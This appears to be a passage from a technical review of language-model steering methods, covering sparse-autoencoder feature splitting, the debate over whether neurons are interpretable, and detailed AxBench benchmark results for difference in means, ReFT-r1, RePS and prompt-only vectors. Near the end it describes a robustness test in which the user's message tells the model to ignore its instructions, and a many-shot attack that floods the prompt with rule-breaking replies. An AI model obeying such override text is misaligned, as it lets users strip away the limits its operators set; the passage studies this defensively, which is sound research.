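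A larger dictionary also divides a subject more finely. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It matters most for removing a concept, because setting one of eleven San Francisco features to zero leaves the other ten in place. A broad feature from a small dictionary may be more useful for steering towards the city than any of the narrow ones.

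Two dictionaries of the same size for the same model can differ, since training starts from random values and can settle on different solutions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's overview of the field, recalls that teams that mapped the same model reported different results. It also describes how labels looked less precise on closer inspection: a supposed "God" feature might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Average interpretability scores aren't enough to show that a dictionary is good, because autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, can produce features that score about as well on common measures as those from trained models.

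By 2025 much of the early enthusiasm had faded. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Some companies also moved away from products they had built around features. The start-up Goodfire had released an interface that let anyone steer Meta's Llama 3 8B through sparse autoencoder features. It has since deprecated both the demonstration and its programming interface, according to a note added in February 2026 to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

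### The claim that neurons are already readable

Researchers had turned to autoencoders because the model's neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron here is one unit in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Many neurons were active on inputs with nothing obvious in common, which researchers attributed to superposition. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with the neurons in the layers below. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

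In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

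Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

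That example also shows that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, adds that it also varies with how many weak activations one includes, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The essay also mentions that in 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. The blog thezvi calls the work valuable but the excitement excessive, and points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

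A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard or both. The percentages alone don't show which.

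Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too generous. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture, and several of the examples still looked to him like mixtures. He also doubts that understanding neurons one by one guarantees a complete account of a model, because a neuron that looks harmless might contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood.

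Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the few neurons that are strongly active. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

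Tigges and colleagues make a more careful claim than Cammarata does. They say that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions, and they accept that some neurons mix unrelated ones. Months earlier, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had independently found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features are. This supports the practical case for working with neurons more than it supports the 90% figure, because sparsity is easier to establish than meaning.

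### Steering with a single neuron

If neurons are readable enough, a feature intervention may not need an autoencoder. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum

a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_N w_N

where a_i is the activation of neuron i, and w_i is a fixed *output vector* stored in the model's weights. The model adds this sum to the residual stream. Changing a neuron's activation from a_i to α therefore adds (α − a_i)w_i, which has the same form as clamping a feature, with w_i in place of the decoder direction. Nobody has to train a dictionary, and there is no reconstruction error to restore.

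A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, whichever input activates it. A neuron that responds to several kinds of input is therefore less of a problem for steering than one whose output vector promotes several unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

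One of their examples shows the gap between label and effect more plainly than the bias study did. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, and an automatic description based on the activating texts did not mention "John", but the connection is obvious from the neuron's output. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so someone who wanted more of the name would have to make the activation more negative.

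In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with the output vectors of individual neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on which passages activated them and what they contributed to the output. The chosen vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods, without needing a dictionary or labelled examples. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled data. If the steering result holds for more behaviours and models, there is much less practical reason to train an autoencoder to find steering directions.

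Another survey pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons, whatever its label, one at a time, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each push. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, so pushing a single neuron can be enough to change how a model describes itself. Another 35,074 replies were off topic, about as many as claimed a new identity. The count alone doesn't show that the neurons behind the new identities represent characters, because random pushes of the same size might also produce some of these replies.

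Changing even a neuron with one clear function can have side effects, because neurons' output vectors overlap, as feature directions do. Neurons are also fewer than the features in a large dictionary, so a narrow concept may have no neuron of its own. Cammarata found that smaller image models used one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger models had a neuron for each kind. Removing knowledge is harder still. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

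## AxBench: steering methods compared on 500 concepts

Most of the studies so far tested one steering method on behaviours its developers had chosen, and each measured success in its own way. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University released AxBench, a benchmark for comparing about a dozen methods on the same concepts, with the same training examples and test instructions. Sparse autoencoder features steered worse than difference in means, and both steered far worse than a plain prompt. Steering performance varied much more among single-layer vectors made in different ways than between difference in means and the features.

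### Concepts, training examples and test instructions

The concepts are short descriptions of features in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. A typical one is "Terms related to online gambling and casinos". A language model wrote a description for each feature, and the website Neuronpedia publishes them. Wu and colleagues took 500 descriptions for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

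Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are replies that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote to include the concept, and half are replies to other instructions, without the concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the instruction asks for minor houses in the novels *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling. The reply compares one house to a slot machine and another to chips on a roulette table. It names only four houses, while an ordinary reply to the same instruction lists ten, so including an unrelated concept can make an answer less useful even without steering.

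For each concept in the steering test, the model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots, at each of 14 steering strengths. Replies to five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength, and replies to the other five at that strength are used to score the method. This takes 140 replies per concept, or 70,000 for one method in one setting. Five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so a method that works only in a narrow range may score lower because the wrong strength was picked.

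The concept is usually unrelated to the instruction, so a high score means that a method can bring an off-topic subject into an otherwise good answer. Reducing sycophancy and preventing blackmail are different tasks, and a method's rank on AxBench may not predict how well it does them.

### How the judge scores a reply

GPT-4o mini also acts as the judge. It gives each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2: c for how well the reply includes the concept, i for how well it relates to the instruction, and f for how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

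S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply with scores (2, 2, 0), which has the right content in unreadable prose, gets 0. One with scores (1, 2, 2) gets 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. An ordinary average would put the two much closer together, at 1.33 and 1.67. The harmonic mean suits this test because one can always get more of a concept by steering harder, and an ordinary average would give a good deal of credit to gibberish about casinos.

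A reply without any zeros scores at least 1, since (1, 1, 1) gives 1. So if a method's average is S, the share of its replies that avoided a zero on all three scales is between S/2 and S. An average of 0.239 means that between 12% and 24% of the replies avoided a zero and the rest scored zero on at least one scale. The low averages below come mainly from replies with a zero, and a method with a low average can still produce some very good replies.

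### The original results

The table gives averages over the four settings. The last column is for a separate test, in which each method must detect whether a text contains the concept. Its score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What it does when steering | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
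| Prompting | Puts a prompt about the concept, written by another model, before the instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Changes activations of prompt tokens at four layers | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | Changes the weights at four layers | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a trained vector at one layer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference in means at one layer | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | Adds a feature's decoder direction at one layer | 0.165 | 0.695 |
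| Linear probe | Adds a classifier's direction at one layer | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised vector | Adds a trained vector at one layer | 0.026 | 0.912 |

LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices to the model's weights. LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns to adjust the activations along a few directions, by an amount that depends on the activation. Neither is single-layer steering, and both train many more parameters than a single vector contains.

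Wu and colleagues subtitled the paper "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", and difference in means did score higher than the features in all four settings. It led by 0.120 and 0.131 at the earlier layer of each model, but by only 0.027 and 0.018 at the later one. On individual concepts, difference in means beat the feature 58.7% of the time, a modest advantage that required 144 labelled examples per concept. ReFT-r1 beat the feature 81.8% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's table of win rates; its text gives 61.6% and 88.0%.)

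On average, difference in means scores 0.074 higher than the features. ReFT-r1 scores 0.304 higher than difference in means, and the supervised vector scores 0.213 lower than difference in means, although all three methods add one vector at one layer. Whether vectors or features steer better here therefore depends on how the vector was made. Features steer much better than vectors if the single-layer baseline is the supervised vector, and much worse if it is ReFT-r1.

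### Good detectors that steer badly

The linear probe and difference in means detect concepts equally well, but difference in means steers more than twice as well. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two entries,

h = (c + b, b)

where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and b depends on some unrelated property, such as how formal the text is. If b has the same average in both groups of examples, the difference in means is (1, 0), which is exactly what the concept contributes. A probe can do better at detection with the direction (1, −1), because (c + b) − b = c, and the formality cancels. But adding five times (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second entry by 5, and the later layers may respond to that as a large change in formality. The encoder and decoder vectors of an autoencoder differ for the same reason.

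The autoencoder results also differed between detection and steering. In the main test, Wu and colleagues used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. In a variant, they instead chose the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, according to Stanford NLP's public *Concept detection leaderboard* for the benchmark. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. As with the bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the inputs that activated a feature were a poor guide to what steering with it would do.

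Detection on AxBench is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scores 0.914, slightly less than the best feature chosen from the examples. Many of the concepts are recognisable from vocabulary alone, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

### Three ways to train one vector

The differences between the trained vectors become clearer from what each training procedure rewards.

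The *linear probe* turns the weighted sum h·w into a probability that the text contains the concept, and training reduces its errors on the labelled examples. Training doesn't involve the layers above the chosen one, so it doesn't favour a vector that changes the model's output in a useful way. Difference in means also ignores the later layers, but it at least equals the average difference in activations between text with the concept and text without it.

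For the *supervised vector*, the training procedure adds w to the activations, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts w to make the example replies with the concept more likely. It minimises

−Σ_t log P(y_t | instruction, earlier tokens, with h + w in place of h)

where y_t is the t-th token of an example reply. This rewards the right thing, since a vector does well only if it makes the model write such replies. It nevertheless came last.

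*ReFT-r1*, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning and introduced in the same paper, combines detection and steering in one vector. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the reading a_j = h_j·w for every token j, and replace negative readings with zero.
2. Average the k largest readings, and call the result m.
3. Add m·w to the activations and run the rest of the model.
4. Adjust w to make the example reply more likely and to shrink the readings outside the top k.

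If k is 2 and the readings are 0.1, 6, 0 and 4, then m is 5, the mean of 6 and 4, and the penalty applies to the 0.1. The penalty helps detection by training the vector to respond to only a few tokens, as an autoencoder feature does. The language-modelling part of the loss trains the vector to steer.

ReFT-r1 also differs from the supervised vector in the strength used during training. ReFT-r1 sets its strength m from the size of the readings. Wu and colleagues also set the test strength as a multiple of the largest reading, so ReFT-r1's vector is used at a scale similar to the one it was trained for. They trained the supervised vector at a fixed strength of 1, and it was the only vector they did not rescale to length one before multiplying it. They also chose most methods' training settings by detection scores, which could easily favour settings that steer badly.

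### Training at realistic strengths

Later results suggest that these details, rather than the objective, caused the supervised vector's failure. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained such a vector with the same language-modelling objective but varied its strength at random among the even numbers from 2 to 20. The score rose from 0.072 to 0.663 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.024 to 0.788 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Both new scores are higher than ReFT-r1's in the same settings.

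A single layer's activations can be hundreds of units long, so a vector must be long enough to affect them. Adam, the training algorithm, moves each entry of the vector by roughly the same amount per step, regardless of the gradient's size. Multiplying the vector by 10 during training therefore makes each step change the activations about ten times as much. This matters when training is short, and the smaller model did best with six passes through 72 examples in batches of 12, which is only 36 steps. The trained vectors were about 20 to 30 units long, so steering at the random strengths changed the activations by roughly 40 to 600 units.

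The random strengths probably don't explain the whole improvement, because Wu, Yu and colleagues also tried 72 combinations of training settings and picked the best by steering score. When they compared training with and without random strengths, the clearest difference was that results without them varied much more from one combination of settings to another. A fixed strength of 1 may sometimes work, but it makes good settings harder to find.

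Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, learned the steering strength during training as well as the direction. They derived starting values for both by analysing what happens as the number of entries in a model's activations grows. For activations with n entries, the vector's entries should start at about 1/√n and the strength at β√n, where β is a constant to be tuned. With n = 2,500, the vector starts with entries of about 0.02 and a length of about 1, and the strength starts at 50β. Their product has entries of about β, so the push per entry stays the same regardless of the model's size. Their best results needed β above 1, so the strength started well above the fixed value of 1 used for the original supervised vector.

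With the language-modelling objective, training both together raised the scores from 0.663 to 0.736 on the 2B model and from 0.788 to 0.821 on the 9B model. It also removed the need to search over 14 strengths for every new concept. The training settings still need a search, but only once for each layer of a model.

### Learning from pairs of replies

The language-modelling objective rewards replies that contain the concept without ever comparing them with ordinary ones. Wu, Yu and colleagues expected a comparison to work better, since developers train chat models to prefer one reply over another. Their method, *reference-free preference steering* (RePS), uses pairs of replies to the same instruction: y⁺, which contains the concept, and y, which does not. With the vector added, the training procedure computes

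Δ = β · (average log-probability per token of y⁺) − (average log-probability per token of y)

and minimises −log σ(Δ), where σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 1, and the averages are −2 for the reply with the concept and −1 for the ordinary reply. Then Δ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two averages, Δ becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

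A second term trains the same vector for suppression. For this term, the procedure removes the part of the activation along the vector, which should make the ordinary reply the more likely one. The two terms need no extra data.

The weight β is larger when the reply with the concept, y⁺, is less likely under the unsteered model than the ordinary reply, y. It equals the unsteered model's log-probability for y minus that for y⁺, with a minimum of 1. For a reply of 100 tokens, a difference of one unit per token would give β = 100. The reply with the concept would then count a hundred times as much as the ordinary reply, making RePS close to the plain language-modelling objective. This may be why the two objectives produced vectors with high cosine similarity for the same concept.

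BiPO, an earlier preference method, instead compares each reply's probability with its probability in the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the model too close to its normal behaviour for a task that requires abnormal replies. The results below also cover two models from the later Gemma 3 family.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
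|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |

RePS scores higher than language modelling in every column, but only slightly on the larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained each vector with a single random seed, and when they repeated some runs, the best scores differed by up to 0.05, so the 0.011 lead on the 12B model is not evidence that RePS is better there. Training the vector better mattered far more than adding preferences. Over the four Gemma 2 settings, the average rose from 0.026 for the original supervised vector to 0.650 with language modelling and random strengths, and then to 0.720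 with RePS.

The choice of layer also matters. The RePS vector scores 0.150 lower at the later layer than at the earlier one in the 2B model, and 0.268 lower in the 9B model. The two concept lists for each model are about equally hard, since prompting scores almost the same on both. Better training does not remove the advantage of the middle layers seen with Contrastive Activation Addition.

More complicated interventions did not reliably help. LoRA and LoReFT, when trained with RePS, matched or beat the vector on the 2B model. But on Gemma 3 12B, LoRA scored 0.950 and LoReFT 0.651, compared with 1.230 for the vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that they may not have found good settings for LoRA and LoReFT. They also tried varying the steering strength by token, reducing it over time, and steering only when a probe detected too little of the concept. None improved the scores by much.

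### How close vectors have come to prompting

In the original averages, prompting scored 0.655 higher than difference in means. ReFT-r1 closed 46% of that gap, and RePS closed 73%. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the RePS vector scored higher than prompting, partly because such a small model often fails to follow the prompt. On the Gemma 3 models, the vector still scored about 0.26 to 0.28 lower than prompting.

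The Gemma 3 results are not directly comparable with the others. They cover 100 concepts and allow replies of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, a limit that Wu, Yu and colleagues chose because prompting did best with it. For these models, they also corrected a flaw in the original training data. AxBench sorts concepts into text, code and mathematics, and takes the training instructions for mathematical concepts from sources such as GSM8K, but all the test instructions come from AlpacaEval. A vector trained on school mathematics is then tested on requests for recipes or advice. This mismatch doesn't affect prompting, which uses no training data, so the original results understate what training can achieve, though it is hard to tell by how much.

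On Stanford NLP's leaderboard, one method is ahead of prompting. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce steering vectors, scores 0.742 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 1.091 at layer 20 of the 9B model. Prompting scores 0.731 and 1.075. The leaderboard's averages, 0.917 and 0.894, exaggerate the difference because HyperSteer's covers only those two settings and prompting's covers all four. Over the same two settings, prompting averages 0.903. (The page calls these numbers win rates, but they are steering scores, and a win rate could not exceed 1.)

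*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a trained shift adapter, which adds learned shifts to the activations, with LoRA on the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B. The adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914, a small difference whose confidence interval (0.021 to 0.072) excludes zero. These scores come from a different procedure and aren't comparable to those on the leaderboard. The difference-in-means directions in the same comparison cover every layer of the model, so the adapter probably isn't a single-layer method either. Still, the result suggests that well-trained additions to the activations can achieve most of what changing the weights does on this task.

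### Steering only four tokens of the prompt

All the single-layer vectors discussed so far in this comparison change the activations at every token, including those the model writes. Bao and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. Their *prompt-only steering vector* changes activations at one layer, and only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The model writes its reply without further intervention, but attention carries the change from those four tokens to later ones.

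| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen 2.5 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| RePS vector on every token | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| The same, with trained strength | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The prompt-only vector beat the others on all three models, and it beat prompting on two of them. It beat prompting on the Qwen model by only 0.042, in a test of 100 concepts. Prompting was clearly better on Gemma 2 9B.

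Steering more of the prompt lowered the overall score. In a smaller test on ten concepts per model, adding a vector to every prompt token gave the strongest presence of the concept and the lowest overall scores, or close to it. On the Qwen model, changing all the prompt tokens gave a concept score of 1.58 and an overall score of 0.88, while changing four gave 1.33 and 1.16. This is probably because changing the whole prompt also changes the instruction, which makes it harder for the model to follow. Bao and colleagues found that the best directions for the two kinds of steering differ, so adding an ordinary steering vector to four tokens does not give the same benefit.

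### A high score can hide a large loss of ability

AxBench measures fluency and relevance to the instruction, but a fluent and relevant reply can still be wrong. Bao and colleagues therefore ran the steered models on shortened versions of GSM8K and the general-knowledge test MMLU. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 concepts. Both kinds of vector come from preference training, and their strength is learned.

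| Method | Mathematics, 2B | Mathematics, 9B | Mathematics, Qwen 32B | Knowledge, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 59.2 |
| Vector on every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 39.2 |

Applying the vectors to every token almost completely destroyed the ability to solve school mathematics problems. These vectors are among the best on AxBench and score well above difference in means. Raj's ten-point loss with Contrastive Activation Addition was much smaller, but Raj chose strengths that limited the damage, whereas Bao and colleagues used the strengths that training had produced. Even prompting lowered the 2B model's mathematics score by 18 points, so some of the loss comes from having to mention a concept such as casinos while solving a problem.

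The mathematics prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with an average of 13 to 21 tokens in the ten-concept test. Changing only four tokens had less influence on the replies in the mathematics test. On the 2B model, the steering score for those replies was 0.39 with the prompt-only vector, 0.70 with the vector on every token and 1.03 with prompting. On Qwen 32B, the prompt-only vector scored higher than the vector on every token (1.08 against 0.90), but prompting scored 1.47. Prompting therefore steered best in long contexts, and it also did the least damage.

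### Where vectors beat prompts

Steering vectors are harder for users to override than prompts. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about form, such as writing only in capital letters, using emojis or including telephone numbers. They tried to stop a model from following each rule, either with a system prompt or by subtracting a vector, while the user's message told the model to ignore its instructions. Replies again had to be fluent and relevant to count as successes, but now they also had to lack the forbidden feature.

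Under attack, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.427 for suppression on Gemma 3 12B and 0.275 on the 27B model. The larger model follows instructions better, including the attacker's. Subtracting a RePS vector scored 0.870 on the 12B model and 0.734 on the 27B. Without an attack, a prompt suppressed ordinary AxBench concepts better than the vector did in all the models tested, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model.

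The vectors could suppress emojis, exclamation marks or a particular language, but worked less well for rules about the past tense, passive sentences and double line breaks. Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that the first group is further from what the model normally writes, so the contrast in the training examples is clearer.

A second attack filled the prompt with up to 200 examples of replies that broke the rule. The vector resisted this attack much better than a system prompt placed before the examples, and about as well as one placed after them. A prompt placed there could leak its text to the user, which a vector cannot do.

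Bao and colleagues found the same advantage in the reverse case, where they steered models towards a concept that the user's request told them to avoid. Prompting was the easiest method to override. The vectors that best resisted such requests were those added to every token at full strength, but these also severely lowered the mathematics scores. Reducing their strength to 80% or 50% did not remove this trade-off.

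### Weaknesses in the test of autoencoders

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions of features are often shallow. Many begin with "terms related to" and describe the vocabulary that activates a feature, even if the feature represents something more abstract. This puts the features at a disadvantage compared with the vectors. GPT-4o mini writes the training examples from the description, so a vector is trained to match the description even if it doesn't fit the feature. The feature is already fixed, so if its description is wrong, the judge marks it down for failing to produce something it never represented.

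AxBench's choice of concepts favors autoencoders, since the autoencoder supposedly has a feature for every concept on the list. This counteracts the bias against autoencoders described above, but the size of each effect is unknown.

The second caveat is that Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned 2B model with features from autoencoders trained on the base version, before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning changes the activations, so a decoder direction from the base model may fit them less well. This mismatch probably does not explain the result, because the 9B model did not have it and the features scored about the same there, averaging 0.166 compared with 0.164 on the 2B model.

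Poor feature selection is a more promising explanation for the low scores. A later entry on Stanford NLP's leaderboard filtered the features before steering and scored 0.508 on the 9B model, about three times the original score.

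## Two studies that retested sparse-autoencoder steering on AxBench

The leaderboard entry of 0.508 is the average of two results that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) obtained in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by discarding features with little direct effect on what the model writes. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen instead gave the features new labels. Both teams reported much higher scores for features than Wu and colleagues had, but both also changed which concepts they tested, and neither reran difference in means. The retests are therefore better evidence about which features steer well than about whether features beat simple vectors.

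### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The feature should promote the 20 highest-scoring tokens most directly, and I will call these its top tokens.

The *input score* measures whether the feature also responds to those tokens. The researchers take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each sentence where the feature is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are also top tokens.

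For the *output score*, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly raised, and find whichever top token the model now ranks highest as the next one. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the value of P without the intervention. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a rank of 25 lowers P by only 0.01%, so for any well-ranked token P is practically its probability. An output score of 0.8 means that raising the feature makes the model about 80 percentage points more likely to write one of the feature's top tokens next. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

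Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference. One in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822 but an output score of almost zero. Raising it moderately after the words "She saw a" did not steer the text toward that concept. Raising it further made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" and its variants as top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At too high a strength, the model only repeated "hair".

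Some features score well on both measures and can behave like the "primary" feature. For example, one whose first top token is "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The last third showed the reverse, and both scores were low in the layers between. The low output scores in the middle layers may not contradict the finding that steering vectors work best there, because the output score only detects features that directly promote particular words. A middle-layer feature for flattery might change a reply through the layers above it without making any one word likely after "In my experience,", and a filter based on the output score would discard it.

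Arad and colleagues first steered with each feature and counted its top tokens in continuations of 50 neutral openings. Each continuation contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 top tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. The increase partly follows from how the features were selected, because the output score already measures whether the model writes a feature's top tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because it uses a separate judge.

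### How much of the gain came from filtering

On AxBench, the researchers steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with and without the filter.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

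Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over the original scores. At layer 20, filtering accounts for 71% of the improvement. At layer 31, the score rose by 0.330, but 0.247 of that, about three quarters, came before any filtering. They suggest that the gain before filtering may have arisen because they drew different instructions or because a language model is an unstable judge. Their procedure also differed from the original in ways that could matter more.

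| | Original AxBench test | New run | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unknown |
| Overall score | Harmonic mean for each reply, then the average | Average on each scale, then the harmonic mean | Higher or unchanged |
| Test instructions | AlpacaEval for every concept | Matched to the concept: text, mathematics or code | Probably higher |
| Strength chosen by | The judge's overall score | Frequency of top tokens relative to perplexity | Probably lower |
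| Unit of strength | The feature's own maximum activation | The largest activation of any feature on the prompt | Unknown |
| Reconstruction error | Not involved, since the vector is simply added | Left out | Probably lower |

The order of averaging can greatly change a score. For example, if one reply includes the concept but ignores the instruction, it might be rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, while a reply that follows the instruction but lacks the concept might be rated 0, 2 and 2. The original test takes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings, which is 0 for both, so the average is 0. The new run averages each scale first, which gives 1, 1 and 2, and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages, which is 1.2, even though neither reply both includes the concept and follows the instruction. For any set of ratings, the new order gives a score at least as high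 as the old one.

This is probably a large part of the explanation, because most of the original replies scored zero on at least one scale. Scoring the same replies both ways would show how large a part. Nothing in the table obviously explains why the new procedure helped layer 31 more than twice as much as layer 20.

The filter itself clearly raises the scores, since they also rise within the new run. But each AxBench concept comes from the description of one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept too. If the feature for online gambling has a low output score, for example, the filter removes online gambling from the test rather than finding a better feature for it. The remaining concepts are probably those closely tied to particular words, which may also be easier to steer toward with a prompt or a difference in means.

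Arad and colleagues did not check this. They copied every other method's scores from the original study. Those scores cover all 500 concepts for each layer and come from the original judge. They also don't list how many concepts remained at each threshold. The uneven scores at layer 20, which fall from 0.373 to 0.338 and then jump to 0.546, may mean that few remained.

Their claim that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20 also needs correcting. The percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602 but was not the best method in any category. Filtered features reach 87% of the score of ReFT-r1 (0.630), the best method that works on activations with a single trained vector. They reach 70% of LoReFT's score and 51% of prompting's.

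At layer 31, the filtered features scored higher than ReFT-r1, 0.470 to 0.401. But this lead of 0.069 is much smaller than the 0.247 that features gained from the new procedure alone, which was not used for ReFT-r1. Vectors trained with the later RePS method scored higher than the filtered features at both layers, even under the original scoring.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that many features had failed on AxBench because their automatic descriptions were wrong, a weakness Wu and colleagues had acknowledged.

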